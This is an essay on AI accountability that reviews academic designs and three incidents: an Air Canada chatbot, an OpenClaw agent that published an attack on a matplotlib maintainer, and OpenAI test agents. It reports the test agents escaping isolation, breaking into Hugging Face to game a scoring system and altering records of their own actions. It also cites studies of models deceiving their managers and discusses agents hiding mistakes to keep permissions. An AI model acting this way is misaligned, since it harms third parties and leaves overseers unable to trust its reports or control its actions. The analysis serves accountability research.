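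Cranefield and Oren observe that research on AI accountability mostly treats software as something for people to monitor and document. They want agents that can also give accounts, demand them from other agents and improve as a result. Suppose a second agent managed the hospital pharmacy's stock and reported that only the stronger version of the drug was available. The dosing agent, as the forum, could ask the stock agent, as the actor, to explain why. It could then check the answer against the delivery records and request a change in how the stock agent reorders.

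Cranefield and Oren set out what an AI agent would have to do to take part in accountability, and which problems researchers would have to solve before building one. They have not built such agents themselves.

### Before, during and after a task

When planning a task, the agent takes into account that it may have to explain its actions. It might choose a plan that keeps a log, or one that people recognise as best practice, over a slightly quicker plan that leaves no record.

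The agent also needs to know how good the result has to be. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes, a passenger cannot reasonably complain when it takes 25, even if 20 was possible. Cranefield and Oren therefore want agents to aim for results that are good enough (economists call this satisficing) when someone may hold them to account. Setting the threshold is difficult because a forum may want speed as well as safety, and may misjudge what the actor can achieve. The forum would also have to revise the threshold as it learned more.

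Bad luck raises a similar problem, because an agent could blame chance for every failure unless it is judged against a standard such as best practice. For example, a city council might maintain its drains to cope with the worst storm in 20 years but not the worst in 100. After an extreme flood, it can defend that decision by showing that other councils do the same. Cranefield and Oren leave open whether best practice is just a set of norms (rules about what agents should do) or must also include the arguments behind them.

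During the task, the agent keeps what Cranefield and Oren call a trace. It contains the relevant facts at each decision, the options considered, the choice with its justification, and the results. Nobody can be sure in advance which facts will be relevant, and the trace may expose information about other people the agent was serving at the same time. Cranefield and Oren suspect there is no provably correct answer to what agents should record, and that organisations may have to decide.

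After the task, the forum has to decide whether an account is worth asking for. It may be if a late taxi made a passenger miss an expensive flight, but not if she lost only a few minutes. The actor then has to decide how much to say. Few people could read an entire trace, so the actor should probably start with a summary and add detail in reply to questions. These would include "why" and "what if" questions, such as whether a different rule would have prevented the failure. Researchers have developed formal rules for dialogues between agents, and ways to find faults in an agent's program by asking it "why", but Cranefield and Oren think much more is needed.

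Finally, the forum judges the conduct and may choose a remedy, even if nobody was at fault. For example, after an accident involving a contractor who followed all the safety rules, a tribunal might recommend new ones. Cranefield and Oren recognise that such remedies can accumulate and create bureaucracy.

People who expect to answer for their decisions may also become overcautious. Cranefield and Oren attribute this side effect to human psychology and think that rational agents could avoid it. That is too optimistic, because they also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, in order to avoid sanctions. Such an agent would have the same reason as a ward manager on a bonus to neglect its other goals.

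### The earthquake example

Cranefield and Oren illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical earthquake. Several countries have sent robots and drones to map the area, clear debris, deliver supplies and rescue casualties. A human operator sets the machines' priorities and norms.

A supply robot, S1, would block the path of a rescue robot, C3, so S1 agrees to take another route, which takes an hour longer. On the way it meets debris that is not on its map. A third robot has to clear the debris, which takes several more hours, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

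The operator asks S1 for an account, and S1 gives its planned path. She asks why it did not take a more direct route, and S1 says that C3 was in the way. C3 explains that it was carrying out an urgent rescue, and she accepts this explanation. She then asks S1 about the longer delay and learns about the obstacle.

Her next and most useful question is why S1 didn't request a special mapping flight. S1 cites a norm that allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the latest map is at least a day old. Its mission's priority was high enough, but its map was only two hours old.

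S1 followed its norm, so the fault was in the norm. The operator lowers the age limit to one hour for all robots working in an earthquake. Under that limit, S1 could have requested the flight. She sends a large drone to deliver the supplies. She also orders the mapping drones to fly more often for a week and postpones their maintenance checks to make time.

The next day turns very cold, and a mapping drone's battery runs down so fast that the drone crashes. The operator's supervisor questions both the operator and the drone, and learns that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator gives every drone a better check.

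A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The supervisor finds that the operator's own remedy, postponing maintenance, caused the failures, and that the operator had not asked a technician about its possible effects. From then on, anyone who wants to reduce maintenance has to consult a technician first.

People do the hardest work in this story. S1 can report a norm and the facts that made it apply, but the operator notices that the norm is unsuitable and chooses a new limit. She also gets one remedy wrong, so she too has to answer to someone. Before setting off, a robot that took a fuller part in accountability might have objected that even a two-hour-old map is unreliable when buildings are still collapsing. It might also have asked her what would happen if the drones missed their maintenance.

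### Agreements made in advance

Earlier designs attempt less but specify it more exactly. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, start from the problem that a system may assign an agent a goal it has no means of achieving. When the agent fails, it is hard to say whether the agent or the organisation should answer for it. They propose five principles:

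1. Agents answer only for what happens within a defined organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role in it.
3. It must know what powers the role carries before accepting it.
4. It answers only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. Before accepting a goal, it may state what it needs, and the organisation may agree or refuse.

The last principle would have helped the nurse. He could have agreed to give the drug only if a colleague was free to check it. If the hospital had accepted this condition and then left him to work alone, the record would show that the hospital had broken the agreement.

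ADOPT is a protocol, a fixed pattern of messages, that puts these principles into practice. The organisation offers a role, and the agent applies for it or declines. The organisation later proposes a goal, the agent states its needs, and both sides confirm. The messages create commitments of the form C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*), in which *x* promises *y* that it will bring about *q* if *p* happens. If *p* happens and *q* does not, *x* has broken the commitment.

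An example from Baldoni and colleagues shows how much this leaves undecided. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in some old walls and Alice to paint them white. Nobody tells Bob which colour of filler to use, so he uses a dark one because he has an open tin of it. Alice then needs twice as much paint as she expected. Under ADOPT, an agent that accepts a goal after asking for too little is accountable when it fails, which seems to make Alice accountable. That answer is clear but not obviously fair, since most bricklayers use white filler, and someone still has to judge what a painter ought to foresee.

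In later work, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, define an accountability agreement, AA(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*). It means that *y* may ask *x* for an account of task *u* once condition *r* holds. Their example is a yoghurt factory:

> production = (take cup ∧ enable filler) · fill cup · put on lid

The symbol ∧ means that both steps must happen, in either order, and a dot means that what comes before it must happen first. A supervising agent answers for the whole process by collecting accounts from the machines responsible for each step.

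An account is a list of relevant events. After each event, the system works out what remains of the task. If the task is to fill a cup and then put a lid on it, only the lid remains once a machine has filled the cup. If a machine puts the lid on before the cup is full, the remainder is 0, meaning nothing can complete the task correctly. The events that led to 0 are an account of the failure. Designers can attach a recovery plan to a failure they foresee, so that if the lids run out, the supervising agent receives a report and orders more.

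This design has two advantages over the hospital's rule. It makes standing explicit, because the software blocks a request from any agent with no right to make it. It also allows for cases where penalties are of little use because the agent did its best, as when a fallen tree blocks the only road to a parcel's destination. But a list of events is not a justification, and the system can recover only from failures that somebody anticipated. Cranefield and Oren consider the design a sound way to build the information phase when engineers have designed the agents to work together. They add the debating phase because agents from different organisations may have different knowledge, plans or norms.

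### Commitments between people

Other computer scientists deny that software can be a party to accountability. Chopra and Singh (2014) argue in *The Thing Itself Speaks* that only people and organisations can owe or demand accounts, and that it makes little sense to call a meeting scheduler accountable for scheduling a meeting. They also distinguish accountability from tracing who did what, since a patient may hold a hospital accountable for leaking her records even if a nurse leaked them. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) takes a position in between, allowing that a drone or robot can owe an account, but only to someone with legal standing. On that view, the dosing agent could answer to the board but could not hold the stock agent to account.

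In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh apply their approach to an earlier study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Emergency nurses had to wait until a nurse in the neurosciences department was ready to hear their report on a patient. The wait could delay the transfer for hours, and the emergency nurses sometimes forgot important details in the meantime. Chopra and Singh would have the neurosciences department authorise the emergency department to upload its reports, and have the emergency department commit to doing so promptly. The hospital would also empower staff to decline work beyond their capacity. If someone broke a commitment, the other side could complain, and the organisation could end the offender's membership or refer the complaint to a wider body.

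This redesign exists only on paper, and Chopra and Singh accept that people might still break their commitments. They argue that other systems "compile out" accountability by turning commitments into fixed procedures. An agent that has only the procedure cannot work out when to depart from it. If the upload failed, an agent that also had the commitment the procedure was meant to fulfil could find another way to get the patient's details to the next nurse.

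### Can an update replace a sanction?

Baldoni and colleagues leave sanctions out of ADOPT because suitable sanctions vary by field. Kun thinks accountability requires sanctions, and includes them in a chain of states. The chain starts when someone delegates a task to an AI system, goes through the usual phases of explanation, debate and judgement, and ends with a sanction and an update to the AI. It can also loop back for more information, or go straight from a request or a discussion to an update.

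Kun models this as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current one. This fits judgement poorly, because a forum that has heard the same excuse three times should be readier to impose a sanction than one hearing it for the first time. The chain is more useful for showing which steps people skipped. In Houston, a school district judged its teachers with secret software, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it worked. The process stalled at the request for an explanation until the teachers won in court, about a decade after the district adopted the software.

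An audit of the hiring company pymetrics got further. The company's staff helped the auditors understand its code, but the auditors reached their judgement without discussing it with the staff. The only sanction was publication, and the company had 30 days beforehand to fix any problems. The company passed the audit.

Kun regards reward and punishment as tools for improving future behaviour. Retraining an AI agent, removing its permissions or withdrawing it can likewise protect the next patient. But sanctions also give an actor a reason to answer truthfully, and retraining gives no such reason to an agent with nothing at stake.

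Losing permissions might provide such a reason if the agent's planning gives weight to keeping them. But it could also lead the agent to hide its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent which admits a mistake loses its permission to set doses for a week, a loss of 4. If it hides the mistake and someone finds out, it loses the permission for good, a loss of 40. If *q* is the probability of discovery, hiding the mistake has an expected loss of 40*q*, so the agent does better by hiding it whenever *q* is below 0.1. The hospital could make discovery more likely by keeping logs that the agent cannot alter, or it could reduce the penalty for an honest report.

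The hospital shouldn't assume that a language model weighs its options like this. It also shouldn't be keen to build an agent that does, because an agent that plans to keep its permissions has a reason to resist losing them. It is safer to update the software and put pressure on its supplier, as the threat of publication put pressure on pymetrics.

### Is a protocol only another procedural rule?

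As with the hospital's rule, an inspector could confirm from a message log that every agent had followed ADOPT without judging whether any of them had behaved well. For example, the stock agent could accept a reasonable goal, receive everything it asked for, and then send a correctly formatted account that left out the one fact that mattered.

This is a serious objection to a protocol that fixes the questions in advance. It is weaker against Cranefield and Oren's proposal, which leaves the questions open and lets the forum change the norms. The operator learned about the age limit on maps by asking a question that no standard form would have included, and she could then rewrite the limit to suit its purpose. Open debate and revisable norms therefore supply part of what a procedural rule lacks. The rest has to come from someone who understands what the norms are for, and the operator did not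 always think far enough ahead, as her mistake about maintenance shows.

The designs also differ in how much of accountability they cover and in what they ask of the software.

| Design | Information | Debate | Judgement | Degree the software reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT (Baldoni and colleagues) | A record of who accepted which goal, and on what conditions | Bargaining beforehand, none afterwards | Shows who broke a commitment, without sanctions | Source of evidence |
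| Accountability agreements (Baldoni and colleagues) | Events, passed up to whoever may ask | None | Starts a recovery plan chosen in advance | Source of evidence, and a very limited respondent |
| Commitments (Chopra and Singh) | States who owes an account to whom | Left to people | Complaint, loss of membership or referral | Source of evidence at most |
| Chain of states (Kun) | Request and response | Included, though often skipped in practice | Sanction, then update | Thing examined, in the pymetrics audit |
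| Accountable agents (Cranefield and Oren) | A trace, and a summary to suit the questioner | Open "why" and "what if" questions | Remedies and new norms | Respondent, and sometimes forum, if anyone can build it |

Software would not bear blame under any of these designs. The agents in the last row would be more than respondents, because they could question and judge others, but their authority would still have to come from the people who deployed them.

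### Language model agents

Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could advise on debates and remedies, which in complex cases may need creativity more than calculation. A language model agent, which can use other software to carry out tasks, could also take part in the debate. Unlike the yoghurt machines, it can respond to questions that nobody planned for. But its explanations may be false, whereas the factory's accounts come from recorded events. A sensible design would therefore keep a separate record of events and let the forum compare the agent's answers with it.

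For a language model agent, such a record would include the agent's instructions, the documents it read, the actions it took and the version of the model. The options it considered are harder to record, because the main evidence for them is the model's own written reasoning. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will require the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months.

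A forum also has to know which agent it is dealing with. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues considered giving agents identifiers, monitoring them while they work, and logging their activity. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and other colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to each running instance, so that anyone dealing with it could look up information about the system. This would help a board tell an instance that ran on Monday from one that ran on Friday. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and within what limits.

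An operator with something to hide could leave the identifier off. Hospitals and banks could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but such an agent could still post insults on a public website. Detailed records also threaten privacy, since a log of a dosing agent's work reveals patients' illnesses.

Researchers have tested how language model agents answer for their work, with discouraging results. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to make money. It often traded on an illegal insider tip, then hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, questioned OpenAI's o1 after it had schemed against its instructions. It kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. These results show that a forum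 with no other evidence can ask good follow-up questions and still not learn the truth. They can't be used to estimate how often current agents lie, because both models are now old and the researchers designed both situations to tempt them.

Cranefield and Oren want researchers to build a shared testbed, such as a simulated earthquake, and to test skills separately before combining them. These skills include judging whether an account explains what happened, noticing that two agents have different beliefs about the world, choosing a remedy, and deciding when to ask for an account. The tasks would start simple and get harder, so that agents would have to revise their norms. A hospital could run a smaller version by planting a faulty norm in its dosing agent and seeing whether staff or another agent could discover it by asking questions.

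## Who has answered when AI agents caused harm?

Software that nobody designed to be accountable has already misled a customer, attacked a volunteer's reputation and broken into another company's servers. The people affected had to work out who to question, and some got much better answers than others.

### A chatbot and a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

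In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this remarkable and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

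The airline was therefore the actor, and the chatbot's answer was only evidence, which Moffatt had saved in a screenshot. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate. The airline replied that the correct rule was on another page, but did not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and nobody explained why it got the rule wrong. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone, but he could count the airline's silence against it. He rejected its defence based on contract terms because it did not produce the contract. It also gave no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so he drew an adverse inference, assuming that any such evidence would not have helped it. An adverse inference works much like the power to penalise a failure to explain,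 which Lindberg considers essential to accountability. It also puts pressure on the party that holds the records, unlike the presumption that postmasters faced in the Horizon prosecutions.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline's representative had said that it had noted the problem so that it could correct the chatbot, but Rivers did not order it to. A forum can award compensation without knowing how software works, but it usually needs an explanation to prevent another mistake.

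### An agent whose operator stayed hidden

Unlike Moffatt, Scott Shambaugh did not know which company to pursue. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had set the task aside for new human contributors. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, published an attack of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. Its other post dated the same day, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed plans to consider appealing to other maintainers and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

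The agent then posted an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). In it, the agent admits that it "crossed a line" and was unfair, acknowledges that maintainers have good reasons for their limits, and promises to focus on the work instead of the people. The apology is better written than many human ones. But the agent left the attack online, and Willison (2026) noted the next day that it still appeared to be busy across other open-source projects.

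Nguyen and colleagues treat those further contributions as a sign that the agent could not learn from consequences. The contributions are weak evidence of this, because the agent had apologised for making a dispute personal, not for offering code, and Shambaugh found no further attacks. The apology is equally weak evidence that the agent had learned, because its operator says they told it to "act more professional" when it reported the negative feedback, which could explain the change of tone.

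Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes a later comment by the agent on who should answer. The agent wrote that an operator differs from a boss, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. But an operator can also switch the agent off. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh sensibly advises against relying on the comment.

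In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had supervised it very little, often telling it to answer comments without consulting them, and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". They had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

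This explanation is plausible, but nobody could test it, because the only independent record was the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. That record shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack about eight hours in. From this and other clues, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. He could not ask for the private messages that might have shown which was true.

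The odds affect how much blame the operator deserves, but not whether they owed Shambaugh an explanation. Someone who tells an agent to answer critics without supervision should expect to be questioned about what it says. The operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive, but an anonymous operator can start again under another name.

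The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh points out that people rely on being able to trace actions to someone. Readers knew who was responsible for the article and could decide whether to trust Ars Technica again, but they did not know who was responsible for MJ Rathbun.

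### Twenty obstacles to accountability

Nguyen and colleagues use the OpenClaw incident to test the broader claim that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". In a March 2026 database search, they found 472 publications, which they narrowed to 14. They added others by following citations, and kept 15 after reading the full texts. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social effects. From the publications and interviews, they drew 20 conditions in nine categories, paraphrased in the table.

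| Category | Conditions | Found for OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of actors | Responsibility spreads within an organisation; it spreads between organisations; models and agents keep adding to the chain; powerful firms escape the rules | 4 of 4 |
| No possible sanction | The actor is not a legal person; it is not a natural person; people assume that nobody can sanction it | 3 of 3 |
| Gaps in regulation | The rules are unclear; practitioners do not know or use them | 2 of 2 |
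| Obscure systems | Nobody can explain an output; nobody can trace a harm to its source | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand, experience or learn from consequences | 1 of 1 |
| Time | The system is too fast for oversight; oversight decays as the system changes | 2 of 2 |
| Displaced accountability | People shift the blame; they defer to the system; they mistake it for a human; whoever is responsible on paper lacks authority | 3 of 4 (all but deference) |
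| Ideology | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | 0 of 1 |
| Economics | Profit or speed takes priority over accountability | 0 of 1 |

They also found eight ways one category makes another worse. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems harder to understand and therefore harder to oversee.

The method is reasonable for drawing up a list, but it is weaker support for the claim that accountability is impossible. The database search required some form of the word "unaccountable", so it favoured writers who already thought that accountability was failing. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the coding, and the interviewers had originally been studying something broader. Still, the interviews revealed a problem that the 15 papers had missed. Many people who build AI have never come across the standards that apply to them, so publishing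 another standard will not help them.

The OpenClaw result of 17 out of 20 is less precise than it sounds because it comes from one case and three public sources: the project's documentation, Shambaugh's report and a security analysis. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the total. Some of their answers also concern the whole project rather than the person operating the agent. They find no designated person to answer for OpenClaw because it has hundreds of contributors, but Shambaugh mainly needed to find one operator. They report that nobody had the authority to intervene because the project has no central off switch, but an operator can stop their own agent.

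At least three of the conditions would apply to almost any AI system. Air Canada's chatbot was not a legal person, was not a human being and could not understand punishment, yet Moffatt still won. The chatbot could not be blamed, but the airline could still answer for it. Counting the conditions is therefore a poor way to measure how unaccountable a situation is. In Shambaugh's case, the missing name did more to prevent accountability than most of the other conditions combined.

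Nguyen and colleagues' discussion is more moderate than their headline claim. They place the conditions on a scale, starting with problems that an organisation can solve with existing measures, such as deciding which employee is responsible. Most of the others would require new laws or different incentives. They consider a problem unsolvable only at the far end, where the would-be actor lacks capacities such as remorse, and even there they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting where people may use the system.

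They could reply that "regardless of effort" applies only while an arrangement stays as it is. That makes the claim true but much less striking, because reformers are usually trying to change the arrangement. Their best point is that a condition may disable one forum but not another. A court can't reach an anonymous operator until somebody identifies them, but the open-source community could still discuss the agent's conduct and refuse its code.

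### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, only after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and by the next day its investigators had connected the attack to agents it was testing. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

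OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, left each other messages and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

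The agents had started leaving messages in May. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. As with the Post Office's directors, the people with the power to intervene had not heard what others in the organisation knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

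OpenAI's account includes facts that embarrass the company. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Some of those 198 may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. They accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI (2026) also states, in a heading of its technical report, that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI explains that it relaxed safeguards to find out what the models could do. A board should ask who decided that monitoring could be relaxed too, and what that person knew about the agents' earlier conduct.

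### What outside investigators could ask

Hugging Face published its own findings on 29 July. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organisations received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI's staff. They had far more evidence than Shambaugh could get. But OpenAI limited their task to the events of 7 to 13 July, which mostly excluded the parts that reflect worst on people rather than agents: the warnings in May and the decision to resume testing after 5 July.

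Even so, the outsiders improved the account. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Many reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. In its own account, OpenAI also recognises that most of the agents had an answer but judged that it might not be enough, although it still describes looking for solutions online as a main cause.

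The agents' written reasoning was valuable evidence, although such reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. In the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, however, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. The agent had therefore produced the objection, whether or not it understood it, but nobody was watching closely enough to act on it.

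Some agents had also tampered with records of their own actions to make their answers look legitimate to the scoring system, so investigators cannot assume that every transcript is accurate.

The agents' messages showed a crude form of accountability among them. When one agent told the others to hold back while it prepared its next step, others reasoned that they should respect this and ask permission. In another exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authority, and a second agent ordered it to go ahead within six minutes. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had authorised any agent to give these orders.

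After the break-in, OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed training runs, strengthened its monitoring and promised to handle incidents more centrally. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, had failed as much as security had. The remedies are useful, but OpenAI chose them itself. Its report also leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about them.

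### Forums that companies do not choose

An outside forum can do more when the company does not decide what the forum may examine. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. Members of a parliament can ask about whatever they think matters, including decisions a company would rather not discuss. But they usually have little power to compel witnesses abroad, so they may depend on a foreign company's cooperation.

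President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such a committee might have made it easier for a warning in May to reach someone with the power to stop the tests. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that withholds information from its auditor risks embarrassment rather than a penalty.

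Illinois has chosen an audit law instead. A law can give an auditor's questions more force than a promise can, but New York's experience with hiring software shows that the law's details matter. An audit helps outsiders only if it covers the important decisions and reaches someone who can act on it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor would have needed access to the records from May, the right to question the staff who had seen the early signs, and a regulator willing to penalise a refusal to cooperate.

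The table compares the chatbot, the OpenClaw agent and the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Question | Air Canada | OpenClaw agent | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the actor? | The airline | An anonymous operator | OpenAI |
| Who asked? | Moffatt, then a tribunal | Shambaugh and the public | Hugging Face, journalists, and investigators whom OpenAI invited |
| Who explained, and what? | The airline denied liability but did not explain the error | The operator described a loosely supervised experiment | OpenAI published a long account of the failures; METR and Redwood analysed one week |
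| Could anyone test the explanation? | Yes, and gaps in the evidence counted against the airline | Barely, from public activity records | Partly, from about 1,300 transcripts |
| What followed? | An order to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars | A conditional apology, and the agent's account went quiet | New safeguards and delayed training, both chosen by OpenAI |
| What did the AI system contribute? | A saved reply | An apology and a confused argument about blame | Written reasoning, and some altered records |
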